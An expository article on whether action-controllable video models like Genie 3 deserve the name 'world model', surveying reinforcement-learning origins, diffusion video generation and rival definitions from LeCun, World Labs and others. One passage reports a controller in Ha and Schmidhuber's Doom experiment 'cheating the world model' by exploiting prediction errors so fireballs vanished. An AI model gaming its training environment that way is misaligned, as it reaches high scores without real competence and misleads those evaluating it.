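# Whether action-controllable video models count as world models

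## Agents, states and predicted video

An action-controllable video model generates video step by step and takes an action as input at each step, such as a key press, a camera move or a command to a robot. Google's Genie 3, for example, generates frames in real time in response to a user's input. Developers of these systems often call them world models. Researchers disagree about whether the name fits, partly because it has two senses. In the narrow sense, a world model predicts what would happen if an agent took given actions, well enough to support decisions. In the broad sense, it is any model that predicts or generates future states or views of the world, whether or not it takes actions as input.

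The narrow sense is older and comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Both sides of the dispute now use that field's vocabulary (state, observation, policy, rollout). Video generators grew out of image synthesis, and describing their basic procedure requires hardly any of these terms.

### The loop between an agent and its world

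Suppose a robot has to push a cup of coffee across a table to a marked spot. The robot's control program is the *agent*. It sends the arm a command, such as a short push to the left, which is an *action*. The action changes the *state* of the world, which is a full description of the situation at that moment, including where the cup is, how fast it is sliding, how much coffee is in it and how slippery the table is. The agent never sees the state directly. It receives an *observation*, here one frame from a camera at table height, which shows the outside of the cup but not the coffee. The agent uses what it has observed to choose its next action, and the cycle repeats.

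This loop is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" refers to the hidden coffee. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. The term "world model" got its technical meaning from this tradition, according to *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds 3D scene generators.

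The classical model of such a world has three parts:

- The transition, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, is the probability that the world ends up in state $s'$ if it was in state $s$ and the agent took action $a$. If the cup is full and the arm gives it a short push, how far does it slide?
- The observation, $p(o \mid s)$, is the probability of seeing $o$ when the state is $s$. With the cup at this spot, what does the camera show?
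- The reward, $r(s, a)$, is a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$. The robot might get 1 for bringing the cup to the mark and lose 1 for knocking it over.

An agent can't always tell from one frame whether a cup is full or empty, so it should also use the past. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the history at time $t$ as all observations $o$ and actions $a$ so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$. The *policy* is the rule or network that turns this history into the next action.

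From the transition and the observation one can work out what the camera should show next, given the history and a chosen action:

$$p(o' \mid h, a) = \sum_{s,\,s'} p(o' \mid s')\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; p(s \mid h)$$

From last to first, the terms on the right-hand side give how likely each state is given the history, where the action would take that state, and what the camera would show there. If the frames so far make it 70% likely that the cup is full, and a certain push moves a full cup 3 cm and an empty one 10 cm, the correct forecast gives a 70% chance to a picture of the cup moved 3 cm and a 30% chance to one of it moved 10 cm. A single picture of the cup moved by the average, about 5 cm, would be wrong in both cases. Once the cup has slid 10 cm, the agent can conclude that it is empty, and every later forecast should agree with that.

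An action-controllable video model learns the left-hand side directly, by predicting the next frame from the history and action. This leaves open whether anything inside the network functions as the states and transitions on the right-hand side.

A *rollout* is a sequence of predicted steps, each built on the one before. The model predicts the frame after the first push, uses that frame as if the camera had taken it to predict the frame after the second push, and so on. Small errors in one frame therefore affect all later predictions.

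The other distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop prediction. In *open-loop* prediction, the model predicts from recorded history. For example, someone films a real arm pushing a cup, gives the model the film up to some moment, and compares its continuation with what the camera recorded. In *closed-loop* prediction, a policy acts on the model's own earlier predictions. The policy receives a predicted frame and chooses a push, the model predicts the result, and no real frame replaces the predicted one. Many models that look strong in open-loop prediction degrade sharply in closed-loop prediction, according to Yu and colleagues.

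### From Craik to neural networks

Accounts of the idea usually start with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions. With such a model, the organism can try out alternatives and pick the best before anything happens to it, as an engineer can reject a bridge design without sending a train over it.

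Craik was also clear that a model must work in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the time, but need not look like it. The book's example is Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines several oscillations to give the height of the tide at a given place, and looks nothing like a tide. Craik's idea therefore included the agent's actions from the beginning but not visual likeness, which weakens the case for treating him as the ancestor of every video generator.

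Around 1990 several researchers built the idea into neural networks. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990) described a "model network" and a control network. The model network learned to predict the agent's next inputs, including special inputs that stood for pain and pleasure, from its current inputs and actions. The training procedure then traced predicted pain back through the model network to the actions that led to it, and adjusted the control network to produce less of it. The model had to predict the ordinary inputs as well as the pain, because early actions affect later pain through those inputs.

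At the same conference, Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990) used the phrase "world model" in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*. Their planner scored plans by what is now called rollout. It fed the predicted state from one copy of the model into the next, once for each action in a plan, and added up the predicted rewards. A year later, Schmidhuber (1991) remarked in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* that people often used the name "adaptive world model" for a module that learns to predict future inputs from previous pairs of inputs and actions.

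Schmidhuber warned in 1990 that the model the controller learns from may be wrong, and in 1991 he complained that existing systems kept no record of how reliable their models' predictions were.

### Training a controller inside a predicted game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the label widely known much later. It describes an agent built from three separately trained parts and tested on two games. Although the system is now small and old, it remains the standard example of what "world model" meant before people began using the term mainly for video generators.

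The more informative test used VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. In the scenario Take Cover, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the player can only dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs is above 750.

The first part, V, is an encoder that compresses each 64-by-64-pixel colour frame into a list of 64 numbers called $z$. Such a list is a *latent*, a compressed internal representation that a model computes and uses in place of raw pixels. V is a variational autoencoder. It learns by compressing frames and rebuilding them, so the 64 numbers come to hold the information that best restores the picture.

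The second part, M, is the predictor. It is a recurrent network, one that carries a memory $h$ from step to step, and it learns

$$P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

Given the current latent, the memory of what came before and the action just taken, M predicts how likely each possible next latent is and whether the player dies ($d$). It represents the prediction for the latent as a mixture of five bell curves, which can capture distinct possibilities, such as a monster shooting or staying put. To advance the predicted game, the program draws one sample from the mixture. A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. When $\tau$ is low, the program nearly always draws the most likely possibility, and when it is high, unlikely ones turn up more often.

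The third part, C, is the controller, and therefore the policy. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and converts the total to "left", "stay" or "right". C has 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million parameters in M and 4.4 million in V. Only 64 of C's weights apply to the latent of the current frame, while the other 1,024 apply to M's memory.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs of the real game with a player that moved at random. They trained V on the frames, then M on the resulting sequences of latents and actions. Next they wrapped M in the game's software interface so that C could play against M's predictions. They trained C with an evolutionary search, which let each of 64 sets of weights play the predicted game 16 times and used the average survival times to propose the next generation. This stage used no real frames, and the program did not need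 to draw pictures because C worked on latents. C played the real game only after this training was finished.

They repeated this at several temperatures. Each score is an average survival time, with the spread between runs after it.

| Temperature | Score in the predicted game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
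| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 1.15, a controller trained entirely on predictions passed the threshold of 750 and beat the best score on the public leaderboard, which was 820. This result made the paper famous, and it supports calling the model a world model in the narrow sense, because its predictions were good enough for a controller to learn from.

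In the top two rows, the controller came close to a perfect score in the predicted game but did slightly worse than random play in the real one. At 0.10, the sampler had so little randomness that it never jumped to the part of the mixture in which a monster shoots, so no fireballs appeared whatever the player did, and the controller had nothing to learn.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw a different failure in their initial experiments, which they call cheating the world model. The search found controllers whose movements kept the predicted monsters from firing during some runs, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. No movement does this in Doom. It worked because M was only approximately right and because C had M's memory among its inputs, which is like letting a player read the game engine's internal variables. Ha and Schmidhuber explain in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*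 (2018), the conference version of the paper, that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it leads to situations unlike the training data, where the model is wrong. This problem is generally called model exploitation, and it has since appeared in much larger systems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the episode under the heading "Playing the Model, Not the Game".

Raising the temperature helped because a trick that depends on one precise error in M stops working when the outcome varies from draw to draw. Too much randomness, however, made the predicted game too hard to learn from. In the table, the score in the predicted game falls steadily as the temperature rises, while the score in the real game climbs and then drops. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to do without the real environment, because choosing by predicted score alone would have selected the controller that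 did worst of the five in the real game.

Image accuracy was also a poor guide to how useful the model was for control. V often got the number of monsters wrong, but the controller, C, still worked. V also reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's side walls in detail, which was useless for dodging, yet failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the task in the other game, a car race seen from above. In the race, C trained in the real game, so M did not have to generate anything. Giving C M's memory as an extra input raised its average score from 632 to 906, just over the 900 needed to solve the task. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe a world model in the older usage as an internal predictor good enough to support control, not necessarily a photorealistic simulation.

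### How a video generator turns noise into frames

Most text-to-video generators work by diffusion. Training begins with a large collection of video clips and captions. The training program takes a clip $x$, picks a noise level $k$, and mixes the clip with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_k = \alpha_k\, x + \sigma_k\, \varepsilon$$

At low noise levels, $\alpha_k$ is close to 1 and the clip is only grainy. At the highest level, almost nothing of the clip remains. The network receives the noisy clip $x_k$, the noise level $k$ and the caption $c$, and predicts the noise that was added. Training minimizes the squared error of that prediction, $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_k, k, c) \rVert^2$, over millions of clips. To predict the noise well, the network has to learn what video looks like, for example that cups have closed outlines and that a hand which enters on the left in one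 frame is a little further right in the next.

Generation works in reverse. The program starts with a block of pure noise the size of a whole clip. The network estimates the noise in it, given the prompt "a robot arm pushes a cup across a table", and the program removes part of that estimated noise. It repeats this, often for dozens of rounds, and the rough layout appears first, then the detail. This process usually runs on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latents into pixels. Many systems also estimate the noise twice in every round, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the clip follows the prompt more closely.

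The rounds of denoising are separate from the passage of time in the video. In the basic version, the model denoises all the frames together. At every round, the last frame, with the cup at its mark, is as blurred or as sharp as the first, and each influences the other. No step computes the second frame by applying a push to the situation in the first.

The procedure therefore requires neither an action nor an explicit state. The training error compares the predicted noise with the noise that was added, so it contains no term for what the arm did and no variable that has to store the weight of the cup. The network may well form internal representations that track the cup, because doing so helps it remove noise, but the method succeeds by its own standard whenever the clip looks like the clips that go with such captions. World Labs describes a model of this type as producing what a viewer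 would see, without an explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Sora, the text-to-video generator that OpenAI presented in 2024 as a step towards simulators of the world, is also of this type.

The difference is visible in the robotics notation of *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026). A one-step world model that predicts images is written $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, where the next observation depends on the current one and an action. A video predictor that follows an instruction is written $p(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \mid o_t, l)$, where the next $H$ frames depend on the current one and a language instruction $l$, with no action as input.

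That last step is debatable. Zhang and colleagues themselves count a language instruction as the most abstract kind of action, and in that sense a prompted video generator does have an action input, though a very coarse one. The prompt is given before the first frame and covers the whole clip, so a user who wants to know what a slightly shorter push would have done to the cup can only reword the prompt and generate another video.

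## What researchers mean by "world model"

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora with a technical report titled *Video generation models as world simulators*. Sora generated clips of up to a minute from a prompt. OpenAI argued that larger video generators were a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world, and cited as evidence some behaviour that nobody had programmed in. Scenes kept their shape as the camera moved through them, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man who bit into a burger left a bite mark. OpenAI also listed failures, such as glass that did not shatter properly.

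In a survey also titled *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trace the debate over whether video generators are world models to this claim. According to The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis made a similar claim about Google's video generator, Veo.

Critics gave different reasons for not calling Sora a world model. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, an article for the research lab of the French data-protection authority, objects that the videos of Sora and Veo are "fixed". A viewer cannot try another action and see what would have happened, so the videos don't help in comparing decisions. Six weeks after Sora's release, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, criticized generative models in general. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk to a Harvard audience, LeCun (2024) said that the world is only partly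 predictable, but a generative model has to predict every detail of it anyway. Letting users control the actions in Sora's videos would therefore answer Chatellier's objection but not LeCun's.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the Sora app, website and API. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a narrower focus. A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team was staying on to do "world simulation research to advance robotics". A company could close a product for the reasons Axios gave however much the model had learned about physics, so the closure is not evidence against the 2024 claim. However, a model used for robotics has to take actions as input, which Sora did not.

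### LeCun's formula

LeCun published his own definition in a 2024 post on LinkedIn that began by noting how much confusion surrounded the term. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitively Inspired Energy-Based World Models*, restate it as a single function of four inputs. With the encoder set apart, as in the blog post *world models* (2026), it has two steps:

$$h(t) = \mathrm{Enc}(x(t))$$

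$$s(t+1) = \mathrm{Pred}(h(t),\, s(t),\, a(t),\, z(t))$$

For the robot that pushes a cup of coffee, $x(t)$ is the latest camera frame, which the encoder Enc turns into a representation $h(t)$. The model's previous estimate of the state, $s(t)$, carries over information from earlier frames. The action $a(t)$ is the push the robot is considering. The last input, $z(t)$, is a latent variable, where "latent" means "unobserved" and not a compressed picture. It represents whatever the model would need to predict exactly but cannot get from its other inputs, such as whether the cup is full.

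The predictor Pred makes one prediction for each value of $z$. If $z$ means "full", it predicts a cup 3 cm further on, and if $z$ means "empty", 10 cm. Drawing "full" 70% of the time gives the same forecast as the earlier transition and observation probabilities. LeCun adds that a planner can also try every value of $z$ and prepare for the worst one, as a robot near the edge of the table should.

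Taken by itself, the formula is generous. Gladstone and colleagues drop the action and the latent variable, let the past frames serve as the state, and get

$$x(t+1) = F(x(1), \dots, x(t)).$$

They conclude that language models and models that generate video frame by frame are both special cases of world models. An action-controllable video model fits the definition more easily because it keeps the action as an input.

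LeCun does not accept that result. In a lecture at Brown University, *World Models: Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, LeCun (2026) defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, then predicts the outcome without predicting every detail. He says world models should be predictors that take an action as input and work in an abstract representation space. Preferably, they should also be differentiable, so that a planner can calculate how a slightly different action would change the outcome. He says they should not be world simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generation systems.

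The lecture adds the requirement that the encoder discard details nobody can predict, such as the flutter of leaves on a tree, whereas the 2024 formula allows an encoder that passes every pixel through unchanged. Many video generators run on compressed latents, but this doesn't meet the requirement, because their encoder has to keep enough detail for a decoder to rebuild the picture. LeCun's preferred design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has no such decoder. It encodes the present as $s_x = \mathrm{Enc}(x)$ and the outcome as $s_y = \mathrm{Enc}(y)$, and trains $\mathrm{Pred}(s_x, a)$ to match $s_y$, in the notation of LeCun (2025).

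LeCun also has a commercial interest in his definition, which excludes Sora, Veo and Genie from the field that his company, AMI Labs, wants to lead. He founded AMI Labs after leaving Meta, and the Brown slides promote it. The company builds agents around JEPA-style world models and aims to become "the main provider of intelligent systems". But he proposed JEPA in 2022, years before the company existed, so his view can't have come from that interest.

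### Renderers, simulators and planners

World Labs sorts world models by which part of the agent's loop they output. A *renderer* outputs observations as pixels for people to view, and succeeds if they look right. A *simulator* outputs state, meaning geometry, physics and dynamics accurate enough for an architect to measure or a robot's control program to train on. A *planner* takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions.

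World Labs classifies both Genie 3 and its own real-time video model, RTFM, as renderers. Genie 3 responds to key presses, but this doesn't affect its category because World Labs classifies models only by their output. It ranks renderers low because a generated city can look flawless in a drone shot but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. World Labs thinks such a model can't be trusted for designing a building or training a robot.

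World Labs counts all three as world models, so it does not deny Genie 3 the name. But it disputes that the name is very informative to a buyer, and it calls simulation the most consequential of the three functions. It describes its own product Marble, which generates 3D scenes from text, pictures or video, as a first move into simulation. This gives it a commercial interest in simulation, which is a reason to give its ranking less weight. Marble outputs a collision mesh, a description of surfaces that a separate physics engine can use. That is more than Genie 3 supplies but less than the dynamics that World Labs requires of a simulator. Chatellier describes models of Marble's type as limited to static environments with no interaction.

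The third category doesn't fit the older vocabulary well. A system that turns observations into actions is a policy, which Ha and Schmidhuber kept separate from the predictive model. World Labs expects the three functions to merge into a single model eventually, so the categories would describe the current market more than they define the term.

### Interaction as the dividing line

In *OpenWorldLib*, Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) try to standardize the definition of a world model, and they published software to go with it. They require a world model to have internal representations built from perception, simulation that depends on actions, and long-term memory, all for the purpose of understanding and predicting a complex world. They start from the transition, observation and reward probabilities used in reinforcement learning, but consider these too weak as a test because many tasks satisfy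 the formulas without serving that purpose.

Text-to-video generation fails Zeng and colleagues' test for a world model because a prompt is not a perception of an environment and the finished clip does not interact with anything. They concede that making such videos shows some grasp of physics. By contrast, they describe interactive video generation as the main focus of world-model research, and name video games and camera-controlled video as prominent examples. They agree with LeCun about Sora, but their list includes action-controllable video models, which his rules out. The Decoder's report that the team had sided with LeCun is therefore right only about Sora.

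Some of the other exclusions are hard to defend. Zeng and colleagues leave out video of talking avatars, partly because its main purpose is entertainment, yet keep generated video games, which have the same purpose. They also include systems that answer questions about pictures and systems that output robot commands, because they treat "world model" as a level of capability that isn't tied to a particular task. By that standard, most of a robot's software belongs to its world model. Several of the authors work at Kuaishou, which makes the video generator Kling, but excluding text-to-video does not help that product.

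*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey from China's Academy of Military Sciences, applies a similar rule to a large body of work. It includes a paper if its model accepts an action or some other condition, uses it to predict future states, and produces results that can serve interaction, control or planning. It excludes pure text-to-video models. The accepted conditions range from key presses and camera positions to language instructions, so the rule depends on whether someone can steer the model's predictions.

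Wang and colleagues then ask whether the world models in the 200 papers they admitted are simulators, and conclude that for now they are not. Of the 163 papers that built a system, only 6 offered a way to query the running model for an object's state or a physical quantity. They write that a generative world model samples from what usually follows in its training data, whereas a simulator solves for how a physical system evolves. They therefore accept the name "world model" for much of the field but reject "simulator", the word OpenAI had used in its title.

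Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as "a foundation world model" that generates playable 3D environments for training and testing agents, and noted that a person or an AI agent can play them with keyboard and mouse. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) call its successor, Genie 3, a general-purpose world model. They define world models as AI systems that use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it, so that agents can predict how an environment will evolve and how their own actions will affect it.

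That definition is close to the narrow sense, since it mentions agents and the effects of their actions. It also matches DeepMind's reason for building Genie. The company regards such models as a stepping stone to artificial general intelligence because they could give agents an unlimited range of training environments, as The Decoder reported at the launch. However, the figures Parker-Holder and Fruchter use to introduce the model describe what a viewer sees: 24 frames a second, a resolution of 720p, and scenes that stay consistent for a few minutes. None of these figures measures whether an action has the right effect. Since January 2026, American subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan have been able to create and explore worlds with Genie 3 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*), and worlds that look right may well be enough for them.

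### The narrow and the broad reading

The two senses that opened this account come from Yu and colleagues. They call the narrow one decision-theoretic. On this reading a world model must support interventional prediction, which means predicting what follows when someone sets an action from outside. They write its target as

$$P(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+H} \mid h_t,\, do(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1})),$$

the probability of the next $H$ observations given the history and a sequence of actions that the agent is made to carry out. The $do$ marks the difference from merely seeing those actions in a recording. The broad reading sets no such target, and accepts predictions in pixels or in any other form.

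Yu and colleagues consider both readings legitimate. They object to collecting evidence under one and drawing conclusions under the other. Video quality is the right thing to measure when a company presents a model as a video generator, but it doesn't show that the same model works as a tool for a robot's decisions. The later part of their paper sets out a ladder of evidence for claims that it does.

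Yu and colleagues give an explanation of how the term spread that is more practical than philosophical. Researchers trained on ordinary video because it is plentiful, while few recordings return repeatedly to the same situation, show different actions taken from it, and label every action and reward. Video generators then became good enough that predicting frames began to look like a plausible way of modelling the world. People started using them in place of test environments or as sources of training data, and once a video model accepted actions, it was natural to treat it as a simulator. Yu and colleagues count six kinds of object now called world models, from environment models with an action input to engines for synthetic data.

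Some authors switch between the two readings within a few pages. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, begin with "internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment", a phrase that requires no action. Zidan and colleagues open with the same phrase. Later they define the model by the probability it assigns to the next state, observation and reward, given the current state and an action. Because that definition requires an action, it excludes the text-to-video generators that the opening phrase could include.

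Researchers who work on planning mostly keep to the narrow reading. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), for instance, describes a world model as something that learns to predict an action's outcome from an observation and a specified action. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) adds conditions for calling such a model good. The encoder $h$ must recover everything about the state from the observations. And the learned dynamics $\hat f$ must agree with reality in the sense that

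$$\hat f(h(x_t),\, a_t) = h(x_{t+1}).$$

On the left, the model encodes the present frame and predicts the effect of a push. On the right, the robot makes the push and the encoder processes the resulting frame. Both should produce the same representation. The state must also be recoverable from the representation, because otherwise an encoder that turns every frame into the same list of zeros would satisfy the equation. This requirement is demanding, and in the cup example no encoder that receives a single frame could meet it, since the frame doesn't show the coffee.

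In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) keep the narrow reading but want it to cover more. They argue that the purpose of a world model is to simulate all the possibilities of the real world on which an agent could act, so that the agent can reason before acting. They write the model as $s' \sim p(s' \mid s, a)$ and apply it well beyond physics. In one example, a person sees someone crying and, before deciding whether to offer help, imagines the possible results: she stops crying, she goes on crying but is grateful, or the helper ends up exhausted.

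Xing and colleagues agree with LeCun that a world model needs actions and exists to support decisions, but they disagree with him about generation. Their proposed architecture, PAN, learns with a generative loss that ties its predictions to observed data, while LeCun recommends abandoning generative models. Researchers who share the narrow definition therefore differ on whether a video model could satisfy it. Xing and colleagues present their critique of rival designs as the case for PAN, so they have a stake in the outcome too.

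Others would rather drop the label. The computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik complains that control theorists have had a perfectly good term, "dynamics model", since 1960, and that "world model" has left people unsure which definition is under discussion. In *World of World Modeling*, a Stanford lecture, Gu (2026) quotes Malik and then defines a world model narrowly, as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning. Gu works on the video generators Veo and Genie at Google DeepMind.

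### Five systems, nine verdicts

The table applies these definitions to five kinds of system. The first two are text-to-video generators and action-controllable video models. The third is a latent predictor for robot planning, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC. It encodes camera frames, predicts how the encoding would change under a candidate robot command, and searches for the commands whose predicted result is closest to the encoding of a goal image. The fourth is Dreamer, a series of reinforcement-learning agents descended from Ha and Schmidhuber's. A Dreamer model keeps a running latent state, predicts the next state and the reward for each action, and trains a policy on rollouts of those predictions. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, it also learns to reconstruct the frames from its latents. The fifth is a physics engine, a program with hand-written laws of motion.

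Where authors don't discuss a system, the entry applies their wording to it.

| Definition | Text-to-video generator | Action-controllable video model | Latent predictor for planning | Dreamer-type model | Physics engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 formula | Special case without actions, if it works frame by frame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the predictor, no encoder |
| LeCun, 2026 lecture | No | No | Yes | Unclear: predicts latents, but learns them by rebuilding pixels | No |
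| World Labs | Yes, a renderer | Yes, a renderer | Yes, a planner once it includes the search | Yes, a planner | Yes, a simulator |
| Zeng and colleagues | No | Yes, given long-term memory | Yes, given long-term memory | Yes, given long-term memory | No, a training ground for one |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the standard of comparison |
| Parker-Holder and Fruchter | No, agents cannot act in it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, not an AI system |
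| Xing and colleagues | No | In form, for a limited domain | In form, for a limited domain | In form, for a limited domain | In form, for physics only |
| Yu and colleagues, narrow | No | If it predicts the effects of actions correctly | If it predicts the effects of actions correctly | If it predicts the effects of actions correctly | Where its equations fit the case |
| Yu and colleagues, broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

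The text-to-video generator fails most definitions because it has no action input, and adding one would make it meet most of the definitions it fails. The remaining disagreement in the column for the action-controllable video model has other causes.

In his lecture, LeCun rejects action-controllable video models as world models because they generate video, whereas he wants predictions in an abstract space that leaves out unpredictable detail. World Labs accepts them but calls them renderers because of their video output. Under the narrow reading of Yu and colleagues, the output can take any form, but the model must correctly predict the consequences of an action. Zeng and colleagues also require memory, but don't specify how many minutes of consistency count as long-term. Wang and colleagues, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter, count a model as a world model based on its inputs and outputs, regardless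 of how well it performs.

Experiments could settle only some of these disagreements. If engineers improved Genie 3 until every push had the correct effect, it would satisfy the narrow reading, and an experiment could show that it did. LeCun's requirement would still exclude it, however accurate it became, because he objects to its design. An experiment could, however, undermine his reason for objecting, for instance by showing that video models plan as well as JEPAs.

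### Why the broad sense might be right

The best case for calling a video generator a world model is that predicting video well may require learning how the world works. Suppose a model has to predict the next frame in a million clips of thrown balls. It could memorize many arcs, but it would predict better and store less if it represented the ball's speed and the pull of gravity. It would also need that representation to predict throws that were not in the clips. Gu makes the general argument with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of ideal prediction that favours the shortest programs that reproduce the data. On this view, finding the shortest program for a phenomenon means finding its causes, so prediction and understanding are the same thing.

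Gu's example from text is a network that OpenAI trained only to predict the next character of product reviews. One of its units came to track whether the review was favourable. Gu expects video prediction to yield physical understanding in the same way. If so, it seems fussy to deny a video model the name "world model" because it lacks an action input, since it already has the hard part, knowledge of dynamics, and engineers can add the controls later. V-JEPA 2-AC gives this some support. Its developers first trained an encoder on video without actions, then froze it and trained the action-conditioned predictor on a much smaller set of robot recordings.

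*WoW* (2025), a robotics paper, says its training objective "compels" a model to internalize physical laws, object permanence and causal relationships. That objective includes the robot's actions, so the claim does not carry over to a generator trained on video alone. "Compels" is also too strong, because the argument from the shortest program holds for an ideal predictor with unlimited computation. A real network gets limited training and may reach most of that predictor's accuracy by learning common visual patterns, so whether it has learned physics has to be tested.

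Gu also cautions in the slides that non-causal correlations in the data prevent a model from generalizing out of distribution, and that the remedy is data from many different interventions. Gu proposes to get this diversity by training on everything. Internet video shows people intervening in the world, but it seldom records the command behind a movement, or what would have happened if the same person in the same situation had pushed harder.

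### Why the narrow sense might be right

The argument for the narrow sense is easiest to see in the rule by which an agent would use the model. Xing and colleagues write it, in slightly simplified notation, as

$$a^*_{t:T-1} = \arg\max_{a_{t:T-1}} \sum_{\hat s_{t+1:T}} \left( \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \gamma_k\, r(g, \hat s_k) + \gamma_T V(\hat s_T) \right) \prod_{i=t}^{T-1} p_f(\hat s_{i+1} \mid \hat s_i, a_i).$$

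The product at the end is the probability that the model $f$ assigns to one particular future if the agent carries out a candidate plan. The bracket is that future's score for the goal $g$, which is the sum of the rewards $r$ along the way and an estimate $V$ of everything afterwards. The weights $\gamma$ make later terms count for less. The agent averages the score over all the futures and picks the plan with the highest average.

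If the model's predictions are lifelike but do not depend on the action, $p_f$ is the same for every plan, so every plan gets the same score and the agent might as well choose at random. Even a perfect model of what usually happens next, averaged over whatever people tend to do, would give the robot no reason to prefer a short push to a long one. A model that responds wrongly to actions is worse, because the agent will confidently prefer the wrong plan. To choose well, the agent needs a model that correctly predicts how outcomes differ between actions, and the general quality of the video can hide errors in that difference.

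The argument is persuasive only to people who want a model to support decisions, which a film studio doesn't. Its defenders also accept a drawback, which is that how accurate a model has to be depends on the decisions at stake. Yu and colleagues point out that fidelity therefore has a clear meaning only relative to a set of policies and outcomes. A model might predict well enough for sliding cups across a table but not nearly well enough for pouring from them. Someone who uses the term in the narrow sense has to name a task before asking whether Genie 3 is a world model.

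## How a video generator is made to respond to actions

A text-to-video generator denoises all the frames of a clip together, so a user can't press a key partway through to affect the rest. To make it respond to actions, engineers have to change the order in which it produces frames and add the action to its inputs. They also need training video whose actions have been recorded or can be inferred.

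### One frame at a time

The usual solution is autoregressive generation, which language models also use to write text word by word. The model generates a frame, receives an action, generates the next frame from everything so far, and repeats. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product with one factor per frame:

$$p(o_1, \dots, o_N \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p(o_n \mid o_0, \dots, o_{n-1},\, a_0, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

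Each factor conditions only on earlier frames and actions, so a push at step 5 can change frame 6 and later frames, but not frame 4.

Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues built GameNGen, a neural network that runs Doom, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that generates single pictures from text (*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, 2024). GameNGen generates each new frame from the last 64 frames and actions, a little over three seconds of play. For speed, it uses four denoising steps per frame instead of the usual dozens, and it reaches 20 frames a second on a single chip. Valevski and colleagues suspect that four steps are enough because Doom's pictures vary little and the previous frames strongly constrain the next one.

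Genie 3 also generates each frame autoregressively, using up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*.

Video models for robots often still generate a whole clip at once, but take a list of commands as an additional input. *Most of the Way There* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Dianjing, a system built from a pretrained generator. Dianjing generates a chunk of 124 frames at once from the commands for that period, then generates the next 124. This works well for checking a plan fixed in advance, but a policy that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one could react only between chunks. Because the frames in a chunk normally influence one another during denoising, a later command can also in principle alter an earlier frame, which never happens in the real world.

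### The action as an extra input

The training objective hardly changes. GameNGen's training program takes a recorded frame, compresses it to a latent $x$, and mixes it with noise $\varepsilon$ as before, so that $x_k = \alpha_k x + \sigma_k \varepsilon$. The network then learns to predict $v = \alpha_k \varepsilon - \sigma_k x$, a combination from which the program can recover both the noise and the clean frame. In slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

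$$\left\lVert\, v - v_\theta(x_k,\, k,\, o_{<n},\, a_{<n}) \,\right\rVert^2.$$

The past frames $o_{<n}$ and actions $a_{<n}$ replace the caption. The formula has no separate term for responding correctly to actions, so an action lowers the error only to the extent that it helps predict the next frame.

Engineers can feed the action into a video generator at several points. Stable Diffusion takes in its prompt through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the picture draw on every word. GameNGen, which is built on Stable Diffusion, turns each key press into a vector and feeds the vectors in where the words used to go. For the first Genie model, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) added the action's vector to the model's internal representation and found that this gave better control than the more common practice of attaching the action to the frame as additional entries.

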